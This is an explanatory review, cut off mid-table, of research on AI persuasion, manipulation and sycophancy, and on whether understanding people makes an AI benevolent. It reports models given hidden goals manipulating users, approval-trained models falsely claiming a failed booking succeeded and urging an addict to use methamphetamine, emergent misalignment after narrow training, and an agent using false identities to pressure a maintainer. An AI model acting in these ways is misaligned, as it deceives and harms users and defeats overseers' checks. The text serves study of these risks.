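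One proposal is that someone who explains selects facts by the asker's purpose, while someone who steers selects them by the conclusion the speaker prefers. Consider the proposal to ban the commissions that insurers pay to advisers. A voter asks a chatbot whether the ban would be good for people with little money. Suppose that, in countries with a ban, complaints about unsuitable policies have fallen by a third and premiums by 4 per cent. Advisers there now charge clients £150 for a consultation, and a quarter of poorer clients have stopped seeing one. (These figures are invented.)

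An answer meant to explain the ban's effects would begin with the fee and the clients who dropped out, because the voter asked about people with little money. It would add that those who still see an adviser seem to get more suitable policies, and that the overall effect depends on what happened to the people who left. An answer could be entirely true and still steer her towards the ban by mentioning only the fall in complaints and premiums, or against it by mentioning only the fee and the lost clients.

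If the voter had said that she buys insurance every year and can easily afford the fee, the explanation should give more weight to premiums and complaints. A skilled persuader would also adapt to her, so this doesn't distinguish explaining from steering. A better test is to keep the voter and the facts the same and change only what the speaker wants, which will reverse a steering answer but should leave an explanation unchanged. Giannouris and colleagues' experiment works in much the same way, and its results suggest that "selecting" has to include order and wording, since a model can mention all four facts and still put the fee in a subordinate clause at the end.

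The proposal also explains what is wrong with the prosecutor's investigation. He would pass the disclosure test, because the judge already knows his aim and his method. But the judge's purpose is to reach the right verdict, which calls for the conclusive test, and he chooses the blood test because it produces more convictions. The proposal is also consistent with Rogers and colleagues' finding about direct questions. People who ask a direct question show the speaker what they need to know, so a speaker who palters in reply can't claim to have misunderstood their purpose.

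One objection is that experts rightly argue for conclusions. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking picks facts that support quitting and doesn't give equal time to the pleasures of tobacco. This helps the patient more than a neutral list would. If this counts as steering, people often need experts to steer them.

But the doctor's conclusion depends on the evidence and on the patient's purpose. She wants him to stop smoking because it is bad for his health, which is what he came to her about. If the evidence pointed the other way, she would change her advice, whereas the insurer's chatbot would recommend the policy regardless. The doctor can also state her recommendation openly and still describe the evidence fairly, including anything that might reasonably change the patient's mind. Giannouris and colleagues similarly point out that a model can pursue an institution's goal through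 an open recommendation without distorting the facts.

This reply doesn't cover every expert. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient should have a vaccine, and the patient asks whether it has any serious side effects. The doctor knows of one that affects about one person in a million, but she expects him to overreact to it, so she answers that millions of people have had the vaccine safely. Her answer is true, and her conclusion follows from the evidence and serves his health. But he wanted to weigh the side effects himself, and she chose her answer to prevent that, so by the proposal's standard she has steered him.

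## Do AI systems manipulate people without being told to?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers chose a conclusion and told the model to argue for it, whereas nobody told the doctor to steer her patient. These experiments measure capability and efficacy. Propensity is harder to measure because a model's behaviour depends heavily on how much direction it receives, which can range from an explicit order to manipulate someone to a task that has nothing to do with influence.

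### An order to manipulate, or only a goal

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) with and without instructions to use manipulative techniques. They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. In the health task, the model promoted one of two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that leaves some people groggy or a slower one with few side effects. In the policy task, where it argued for or against a national policy, it used manipulative techniques in 30.3 per cent of replies when told to use them and in 8.8 per cent when given only a covert goal.

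Both percentages are uncertain, so the gap between the two prompts is more reliable than either one. The language model that counted the techniques was correct on about 95 per cent of clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of borderline ones. People find such cases difficult too. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two researchers labelled 100 replies from a manipulative chatbot and agreed only moderately with each other, while an AI classifier hardly agreed with them.

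Akbulut and colleagues also simulated policy conversations, with a language model playing the participant. This let them add a version of Gemini that had no conclusion to promote and only had to help the user decide. Manipulative techniques appeared in 1.9 per cent of its replies, compared with 22.3 per cent when Gemini had a covert goal and 64.5 per cent when it also had instructions to manipulate. The last two figures are more than twice those from real conversations, so the 1.9 per cent may also be too high. Casting doubt on the user's sources of information, which can be good advice, was relatively common among the techniques counted in the version with no conclusion to promote.

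Gemini 3 Pro seldom used manipulative techniques when it had nothing to promote, but the researchers counted only eight: appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, and making people doubt either their surroundings or their own perception. Flattery was not among them, so a model that flattered every user could still score zero.

### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

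The table shows how many people the model influenced. "Switched sides" covers only people who began on the side opposite the one promoted by the model or the cards. The money was a donation in the policy task, a stake in the chosen investment in the finance task, and part of a bonus given up for a trial of the supplement in the health task. The percentages come from the study's published counts.

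| Outcome | One-sided cards | AI with a covert goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI influenced people most in finance, the only domain where it significantly changed what they did with their money. In policy, it made them more willing to sign a petition. About 39 per cent signed after talking to the model given only a goal and 40 per cent after talking to the one told to manipulate, compared with 34 per cent of those who read the cards. Results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries.

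The order to manipulate made little difference except on health. There, the model did no better than the cards when it had only a covert goal, but clearly better when it had the order. Manipulation may not fully explain this, because participants in the health task found the model repetitive and poorly informed. They rated its knowledge at only 2.8 out of 5 when it had just a goal. The order raised this to 3.3, so it may have helped partly by making the model less tedious. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health kept it close to the information it had been given. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other people, which left the model less room to improve on them.

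In the policy conversations, where the researchers counted techniques, a higher count didn't bring more success. One possible reason, among several, is that some techniques may help persuade people while others hinder it. People changed their minds less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those where the model maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their sources. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for having tested many of them. A model might also appeal to fear because someone has already resisted its other arguments.

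Another reason is that the count excludes most of what the model wrote. Even when told to manipulate, it used none of the eight techniques in about 70 per cent of its policy replies. Both versions could fill those replies with facts and arguments, which seem to account for much of the persuasion in other experiments. If so, tripling the number of manipulative replies would change only a small part of the model's influence. It would still increase process harm, since a manipulative reply can bypass someone's judgement without changing her mind.

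### Hidden incentives

A business is more likely to give its chatbot an aim than a list of manipulative techniques. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the aim alone matters. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the money scenarios, the harmful options were products that did not exist, were excessive, or would make the buyer dependent on them. In the emotional scenarios, the harmful options were to give up on the problem, vent, or blame oneself.

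Participants talked to one of three AI agents. A neutral agent advised them in their own interest, a second secretly tried to move them towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
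| Money: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotions: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for money, but its reported effect sizes match the ones here.)

The hidden aim raised harmful switches by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision, and the tactics did not raise them further. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. It was enough in the sense that nobody had to teach the agents any psychology, but the researchers had told them to influence people covertly, so the agents did not come up with the concealment themselves. The decisions were also hypothetical, and the agents ran on a model available by early 2025.

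In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied conversations closer to everyday use. Each of 1,035 people in the US and UK chose a question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In some groups the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as encouraging risky investments or emotional dependence on AI. In others its hidden incentive was meant to help the user, and in two more it gave balanced advice with no hidden incentive. In the groups with an incentive, the model could choose from three manipulative tactics at every turn, or use none.

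People whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01), though the paper doesn't specify the comparison group. If 30 per cent would have moved that way without the incentive, about 46 per cent would with it.

The study's average belief change of 15.7 points on a 100-point scale includes people who got balanced advice and counts movement in either direction, so it does not isolate the effect of manipulation. If one person's rating rises by 15 points and another's falls by 15, the average change is 15 points even though the group's average rating stays the same.

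Shen and colleagues also ran existing automated tests for manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion on all the conversations. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how far beliefs moved, and the ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. This agrees with the Google DeepMind result, which came from a different model and different measures of manipulation.

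*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* adapted the harmful version of this experiment to a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with 488 new participants. Half saw labels that identified manipulative replies and named the hidden incentive, and their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the agent's objective. Much of the influence apparently depended on users not knowing the agent's aim, though some of the drop may have come from general distrust.

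In all three studies, the manipulative agents had instructions to steer people secretly. The results are strong evidence about what happens when a company wants to exploit its users, but they provide little evidence about a company that only wants to please them.

### How training for approval selects for flattery

Training can give a model an incentive that appears in no prompt. Suppose a man describes a quarrel with his sister in which he was in the wrong, and asks a chatbot whether he was right. At first the model tells him the truth 90 per cent of the time and flatters him the other 10 per cent. Users approve of 60 per cent of the honest replies and 75 per cent of the flattering ones. The developer then trains the model to win approval.

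The training algorithm makes approved kinds of reply more likely, and a common version also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The mathematically best solution then multiplies the odds of flattery by

e^(difference in approval / β),

where e is about 2.72 and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05, the multiplier is e^(0.15/0.05) = e³, or about 20. The odds of flattery go from 1 to 9 to about 20 to 9, so the model now flatters the man 69 per cent of the time. Nobody asked for flattery. It was enough that the model sometimes flattered people and that they liked it slightly more when it did.

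The same process can teach a model to single people out. Suppose that 2 users in every 100 are susceptible to a kind of manipulative advice that the other 98 dislike:

| | Approve of sound advice | Approve of manipulative advice |
|---|---|---|
| 98 ordinary users | 70% | 10% |
| 2 susceptible users | 50% | 95% |

A model that can't tell the users apart does best by giving everyone sound advice, which gets 69.6 per cent approval on average, compared with 11.7 per cent for manipulating everyone. A model that recognises the two susceptible users can raise the average to 70.5 per cent by manipulating them and advising the others well. The gain is less than a percentage point, so a developer watching the average might not notice it. The algorithm still rewards the manipulation, because it adjusts the model according to how each conversation went. Here a better understanding of people makes the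 outcome worse, because the model needs it to identify the users it can manipulate.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained small models, including Llama 3 8B, on feedback from simulated users who wanted things like emotional support or help with a booking. The models learned to say what earned good ratings, including that a failed booking had succeeded. In one conversation, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, models learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with the rest.

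Ordinary tests for sycophancy often missed the bad behavior because the models showed it only with users who rewarded it. Adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The models are old and small by current standards, and the users were language models with simple rules for giving approval. The experiment is good evidence that approval training can produce targeted manipulation, but we can't infer much from it about how often commercial training does.

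### Sycophancy in commercial models

A milder case occurred in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, had weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

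A 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues suggests that the problem is widespread. It compared advice on personal matters from eleven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 (August 2025), with advice from people. The models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. Some questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum's members had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster about half the time.

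Cheng and colleagues then measured the effects of sycophancy in experiments with about 2,400 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. If a developer trains the next model on ratings like these, the training will reward the behaviour that impaired the raters' judgement. That impairment also makes the raters poor judges of the AI's intentions.

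Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. A sycophantic model agrees with whatever the user already thinks, so it need not be trying to bring about any particular belief. If manipulation requires trickery or concealment, the model may just be giving bad advice. By Klenk's account, it looks manipulative if it aims at approval, because it would flatter the man whether or not he had treated his sister well.

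Users' ratings might not discourage more deliberate manipulation either. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy task, participants rated the model's helpfulness at 4.25 out of 5 when it had only a covert goal and 4.24 when it was also told to manipulate them. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, 86.4 per cent of people found the agent with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 87.1 per cent for the neutral agent. The gap was wider in the money scenarios, at 86.8 and 97.5 per cent, and some participants there mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. But training a chatbot on ratings from the emotional scenarios would have done almost nothing to steer it towards honest advice.

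### Habits, means and goals

AI systems can also manipulate people during work that isn't about influencing anyone. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent working on an unrelated task had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

A system might manipulate someone without being told to for at least three reasons. It may have a learned habit of giving certain kinds of replies because similar ones earned rewards in training, whether or not they achieve anything now. It may be using manipulation to reach a goal that someone assigned to it, as an ambitious salesman might. Or it may have a goal that nobody assigned, which it pursues across different tasks, even when doing so makes it perform those tasks worse.

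Sycophancy fits the first explanation best. Models flatter people who ask for an honest opinion, even though no one has requested flattery or given the models a reason to win them over. Akbulut and colleagues' results fit the second. In their simulations, the share of manipulative replies dropped from 22.3 to 1.9 per cent when Gemini no longer had a conclusion to promote, as one would expect if the manipulation served the assigned goal. The maintainer's case also looks like a means to an end, because the pressure apparently served the agent's task. A single incident doesn't show how often agents do this, and because of the refusal, it is evidence of propensity but not of efficacy.

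Williams and colleagues' models are harder to classify. They adapted to each user, which looks like planning, and Carroll and colleagues treat such adaptation as a sign of intent. But a model could get the same result by associating certain phrases with certain replies, and training would reward that habit as much as it would reward a plan.

None of these studies found a model steering people towards a goal of its own, but they weren't designed to look for one. Some gave the model a goal, some rewarded it for winning approval, and some measured how often it flattered people. A more direct test would give a model many different assignments and check whether it pushes people in the same direction in all of them. For instance, it might encourage people to rely on AI whether it was selling insurance or planning a holiday. Even that could be a habit the model learned from being trained on people's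 approval, if those who relied on it had given it better ratings.

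## Does understanding people make an AI care about them?

The adviser who mentions his client's father whenever she hesitates knows exactly what she fears and uses it against her. Williams and colleagues' small models also had to recognise susceptible users before they could single them out. These cases suggest that understanding people doesn't require caring about them. But perhaps this understanding is shallow, and anyone who fully grasped the client's fear would want to spare her.

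### Beliefs, desires and goals

Suppose the adviser believes that his client wants the cheapest policy that would protect her children. This belief leads him to recommend that policy if he wants to help her, but to keep quiet about it if he wants a bigger commission. According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after the philosopher David Hume, a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the theory as probably still dominant, though many philosophers reject it.

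The most sophisticated argument for the theory is that beliefs and desires have opposite "directions of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, while someone with a desire tries to make the world fit it. If the adviser learns that the client isn't afraid, he should stop believing that she is, but learning that she hasn't signed gives him no reason to stop wanting her to. So understanding her more accurately doesn't by itself change what he wants from her.

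In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) applied a similar idea to machines. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A very intelligent system could use that skill to cure diseases or count the grains of sand on a beach. If it needed people's help with the counting, it would have a reason to understand them very well.

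Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a system that wanted to be stupid and could modify itself might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which minds are possible, not how likely a particular training method is to produce a caring or an indifferent system, so it can't show that today's models don't care about people.

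In 2013, the writer Rob Bensinger defended a related argument against critics such as Richard Loosemore. Loosemore thought that a machine told to maximise human pleasure would have to be very stupid to put everyone on a dopamine drip, and that a machine that stupid would be harmless. Bensinger replied that a superintelligent "genie" could know exactly what its makers meant and still not care, because it would pursue the goal they had actually programmed. They would have written that goal before the system was clever enough to correct their mistakes. Its later understanding would help it pursue the goal but give it no reason to replace it.

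Language models don't fit the second half of this argument well. They learn a great deal about what people mean before developers train them to follow instructions, and nobody writes their goals by hand. Unlike Bensinger's programmers, developers can therefore use the model's understanding. But they still have to get the model to act on it, and training that rewards approval may teach it to use the same understanding to flatter people.

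### Empathy in people

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, working out what someone feels, from affective empathy, being moved by it. A swindler needs cognitive empathy and may do better without affective empathy. People with psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves callousness and a lack of remorse, are the usual example of people with only the cognitive kind.

In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people while they watched videos of hands touching affectionately or painfully. In the offenders, the brain regions involved in feeling such touches responded less than in the other group. When the researchers asked both groups to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, much of the difference disappeared. The offenders apparently had some capacity for affective empathy but didn't use it spontaneously. However,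 the study was small, and brain activity is only indirect evidence of concern.

Psychopaths may not fully understand morality. Some research suggests they are worse than other people at distinguishing moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to work. Some philosophers infer that psychopaths' moral concepts are impaired. If so, psychopaths aren't examples of people who know what is right but don't care.

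Certain patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, an area at the front of the brain, may be a better example. The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that they reason about morality normally but lack the usual emotional responses and motivation. Her critics reply that the patients may not really be making moral judgements, or may be motivated after all. Patients injured as adults are not usually violent, unlike some who were injured as children, but this could be due to either moral motivation or old habits. Roskies herself has called the evidence inconclusive. These cases show that understanding and concern are partly separable in people, but not that either can exist entirely without the other.

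### Does moral knowledge motivate?

Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. In the strongest version, which the philosopher J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato, knowledge of the good overrides every other inclination. If that were true of all minds, a sufficiently wise AI would have to be good. Many of the minds Bostrom considers possible could then not exist, because no system could combine complete moral knowledge with a goal like counting sand.

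Few philosophers now go that far, but there is a good argument for a weaker version. If a woman who protests outside abortion clinics becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. Motivation usually changes with moral judgement, and internalists think the best explanation is that the judgement itself motivates. Some philosophers add that full moral understanding involves seeing a situation as a good person sees it. On this view, the adviser's fault is partly one of understanding, because he knows that his client is afraid but doesn't see her fear as a reason to be gentle.

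Critics of internalism explain the protester's change of heart by a separate desire to do what is right, which most people happen to have. As Bromwich (2013) notes, they also cite psychopaths and people with depression as apparent exceptions to internalism. Another case is an aid worker who, after twenty years, still thinks she ought to help the poor but no longer feels moved to. Internalists can reply that depression interferes with motivation, or that someone who is never moved doesn't really hold the moral belief.

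Bostrom thinks his thesis could survive even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a system might be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. The insurer's chatbot needs to predict that the client will feel betrayed if she discovers a hidden fee, but it doesn't need to judge that betraying her would be wrong. Tests of theory of mind measure the ability to make such predictions, whereas internalism is a theory about moral judgments.

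Internalism, the view that a real moral judgement must motivate whoever makes it, offers only limited reassurance about AI. A model can write an excellent essay on why exploiting grief is wrong, but if internalism is true, we can't tell whether the essay expresses a real moral judgement until we know what motivates the model. Even a real judgement need only motivate it a little, so another aim could still outweigh it.

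### Do human concerns come with human writing?

A more practical reason for optimism is that language models learn from people. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that counted sand than one with human-like values, but he also wrote that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives. A language model might also pick up some human concerns, though it isn't a copy of anyone's brain, because it learns to predict an enormous amount of text in which people comfort each other, keep promises and regret causing harm.

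In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or "personas", and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If developers reward kind and honest replies, post-training may select the sort of character who would give them, along with that character's other traits. Concern for people could then extend to situations the training never covered.

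A pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters already exists in models before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful professionals. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training text produced better-behaved assistants, while adding descriptions of badly behaved ones had the opposite effect.

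But the same text teaches models to simulate people who care about nobody. In one example, a model that had only been pre-trained continues a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent what both of them want, and nothing in the task favours Linda. So pre-training could teach a model what people care about without making the model care about any of it.

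### When narrow training changes a character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model's character could change quickly. After they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, it sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment. The researchers trained GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and each set affected the model's answers on other subjects too. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Rewarding bad answers in reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025.

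The researchers then looked for features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that match recognisable themes. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", became more active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. When the researchers strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, those models behaved better. The training seems to have made the model more like the sort of character who would give bad advice, much as Marks and colleagues' account would predict.

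The damage was easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. So few programming examples can't have taught it why robbing banks is wrong. It must have kept most of that knowledge while behaving badly. This is strong evidence that knowing what is good for people doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well.

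That inference may need qualification. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that narrow training can also damage a model's ability to represent different characters. If so, some of its understanding deteriorates along with its behaviour. The apparent cure may also be incomplete, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that after common remedies a model can still behave badly when something in the context triggers it.

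Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested whether a model takes on a character just from being trained on text about one. They used four small or medium-sized open models. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to test questions were misaligned. The researchers traced the features responsible to web pages about villains and domination. Training the models further on those pages did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on AI-written questions and answers based on the same material did.

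Training a model on text about villains doesn't necessarily make it villainous, and training it on text about kind people may not be enough to make it kind. Training it to answer as a particular character seems to matter more. Tice and colleagues found that the text a model is trained on can still have some effect, at least when the text describes AI systems and is included in pre-training.

A model's description of itself can also differ from its behavior. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B, a 2024 model, on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the versions that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, but others identified themselves as aligned. The training may have changed the model's conduct without changing its self-description, so the mismatch need not be the hypocrisy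 or self-deception we might see in a person.

Nor do honesty and concern for people always go together. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, also from 2024. After training it on risky financial advice, the researchers adjusted its internal activity in the direction associated with honesty:

| Llama 3.3 70B | Misaligned answers | Honesty score |
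|---|---|---|
| Before the financial training | 0.0% | 56.3% |
| After it | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| After steering towards honesty | 24.2% | 79.4% |

The adjusted model was more honest than the original, but nearly a quarter of its answers were still misaligned. Similarly, an adviser could stop lying to clients but keep selling them harmful policies.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) comes closest to testing whether changing a model's beliefs changes its character. When models learn to cheat on tasks to earn a reward, they often start to misbehave in other ways. Telling a model during training that the cheating is acceptable largely prevents this wider misbehaviour, presumably because cheating with permission isn't a sign of bad character. The researchers tried to get the same result by training a model on documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model accepted the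 claim and defended it in debate, but the belief didn't stop its misbehaviour from spreading.

This evidence supports a modest version of the optimistic view. Training starts from characters that resemble people, so developers don't have to build concern for others from nothing, and good traits may spread as bad ones do. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before narrow training partly predicts how well it will answer particular questions afterwards, so its earlier training still matters. But the same human knowledge can support a kind character or a cruel one, and a few thousand training examples can be enough to switch between them. The researchers chose harmful examples to cause the switch, so these experiments don't show that ordinary assistants are secretly malicious.

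### Why care needs understanding

Someone who cares about people can still do them a lot of harm by misunderstanding them. A kind but ignorant adviser might sell a frightened client the most generous insurance policy, not realising that she can't keep up the premiums and will lose her cover within a year.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a machine that grants wishes but has no information about what else people value. Its user has a button to press if a wish turns out badly, and the machine avoids any future in which the user presses it. When a wish goes wrong, the user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and kills them before they can press it. The machine has done what its makers specified. It has no goodwill, but someone who meant well could make the same mistake if they thought only the button mattered.

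Understanding people can help someone do good or harm, depending on their aims. Suppose half of all bereaved people want to talk and half want to be left alone. Giving someone what they want does 10 units of good, and getting it wrong does 10 units of harm. A well-wisher who can't tell which people want to talk does no net good on average. One who judges correctly 90 per cent of the time does an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 units of good, while a malicious person who has the same insight but does the opposite does 8 units of harm. If mistakes did 20 units of harm, the well-wisher who had to guess would do 5 units of net harm on average.

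So a good aim isn't enough to make the effect good. A benevolent model that thought people were as rational as Zhang and Ma's digital twins, for example, would give poor advice to someone afraid of a vaccine. Understanding people also includes knowing which decisions they want to make for themselves. The doctor who avoided her patient's question about side effects cared about his health, but she either missed or ignored his wish to weigh the risk himself. The same understanding can serve a good aim or a bad one, so a high score on a test of theory of mind shouldn't count against a model.

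### Playing a caring character

If a model can switch characters so easily, it may be wrong to say that the model itself cares about anyone. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that we think of chatbots as playing roles. In their example, a chatbot playing a guessing game claims to have thought of an object. Unlike a person, it may not have settled on one, so if we return to the same point in the game several times and ask for the answer, it can name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. Similarly, there may be no settled concern behind a sympathetic message, only a range of characters who could have written it.

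Shanahan and colleagues think a model playing a character bent on survival could still do real damage. By the same reasoning, a model playing a good doctor can help people. The role-play view gives us a reason not to infer feelings from words, but we can't use it to predict how the character will behave next.

How the model's character is chosen also matters. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a forum post, argues that most AI companies want an assistant that is always cheerful and never embarrasses them, and leave the model to infer what sort of person acts like that. That person is probably a customer service worker, who may be kind to customers mainly because the job requires it.

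Marks and colleagues consider whether training that rewards engagement might teach a model to try out characters and keep whichever one holds the user's attention. For a lonely user, that could be a devoted friend. This character might want only what is best for her, even though the process that chose it served the company's interest in keeping her talking. They regard this as one of several possibilities, which range from a model with its own alien goals behind the character to a simulator with no goals at all.

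One experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its role. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, an unfinished message in which a user planned to toss a coin and ask for help with a probability problem if it came up heads, or with poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The model had to continue the user's message, so the Assistant wasn't speaking. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, it systematically favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the version without post-training usually gave both results about equal odds. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle how much agency lies outside the Assistant character.

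### A functional definition

Benevolence can be defined functionally, by what the system does, without settling what is behind the character. A model is benevolent towards someone if it reliably promotes her good when nothing else rewards it for doing so. Suppose the insurer's chatbot learns that a client already has free cover through her employer. Telling her would lose the sale and make her cross with herself for having paid twice. A model that served the insurer or sought her approval would have reason to keep quiet, while a benevolent one would tell her.

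The definition has to refer to what training rewarded, such as approval or sales, and to what the model does when these conflict with someone's good. Otherwise a model in use might seem to meet it automatically, since its training is over and it usually isn't being rewarded for anything. It doesn't matter if training also rewarded kindness, as long as the kindness doesn't now depend on the reward. Parents praise children for being kind, and we don't conclude that their kindness as adults is fake.

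The definition also has to specify how stable the disposition must be. A few thousand examples of bad advice can make a kind model malicious, but a brain injury can make a kind person callous, and that doesn't show the earlier kindness was fake. It seems too strict to require that benevolence survive any change to the system. A character that vanished whenever a user asked for a different one, or whenever the model thought nobody was checking, would be a much better reason for doubt. (How observers could detect this is a separate problem.)

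The functional definition of caring is useful even if, as some people will object, a system without feelings can't care about anyone for their own sake. If caring requires experience, a model could meet the definition perfectly and still not care. But feelings are neither necessary nor sufficient for the conduct the definition describes. A nurse can be too tired to feel anything and still look after her patient properly. A relative who feels the patient's pain may leave the room to escape it.

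The functional definition and the role-play view are therefore compatible. A caring character that a model always played, even when this meant sacrificing everything else its training had rewarded, would be benevolent in the functional sense. A devoted friend character chosen to keep a lonely user talking would probably not meet that definition, because sooner or later she would be better off closing the app and calling her sister, which conflicts with keeping her talking.

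## Why does skilled, helpful behaviour not reveal an AI's intentions?

A chatbot whose goal is to keep a lonely woman talking will usually behave the same way as one whose goal is her wellbeing. Both will answer patiently if she complains about her manager or asks how to cook lentils. They differ only when she ought to call her sister, because the first will try to keep her talking while the second will encourage her to call. Someone who reads only the other conversations can't tell the two chatbots apart.

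The same goes for any strategic system, meaning one that helps people because helping serves another aim, such as sales, good ratings or a goal of its own. While helping serves that aim, a strategic system that understands people well enough can do whatever a benevolent one would do. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states more generally that tests of behaviour can't distinguish between two hypotheses about a system if both predict the same behaviour in the tests and differ only outside them. Better tests don't remove this limit, as long as their number is finite and behaviour is the only evidence.

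### What a hundred helpful acts are worth

Helpful behaviour is usually some evidence of benevolence, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose an observer is 80 per cent confident that a chatbot is benevolent, and thinks that otherwise it is strategic. A benevolent system would act helpfully 99 per cent of the time and a strategic one 98 per cent. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

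The observer's starting odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Each helpful act multiplies them by 0.99 / 0.98, or about 1.01. A hundred independent helpful acts multiply them by (0.99 / 0.98)^100, or about 2.76, which raises the odds to about 11 to 1 and the observer's confidence from 80 per cent to about 92. If both kinds of system acted helpfully equally often, the multiplier would be 1, and any number of helpful acts would leave the observer at 80 per cent.

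Now suppose the chatbot learns that a client already has free cover through her employer. A benevolent system would tell her with probability 0.95, and a strategic one with probability 0.30. If it tells her, the odds that it is benevolent rather than strategic go up by a factor of 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2.

| What the observer sees | Chance if benevolent | Chance if strategic | Confidence afterwards |
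|---|---|---|---|
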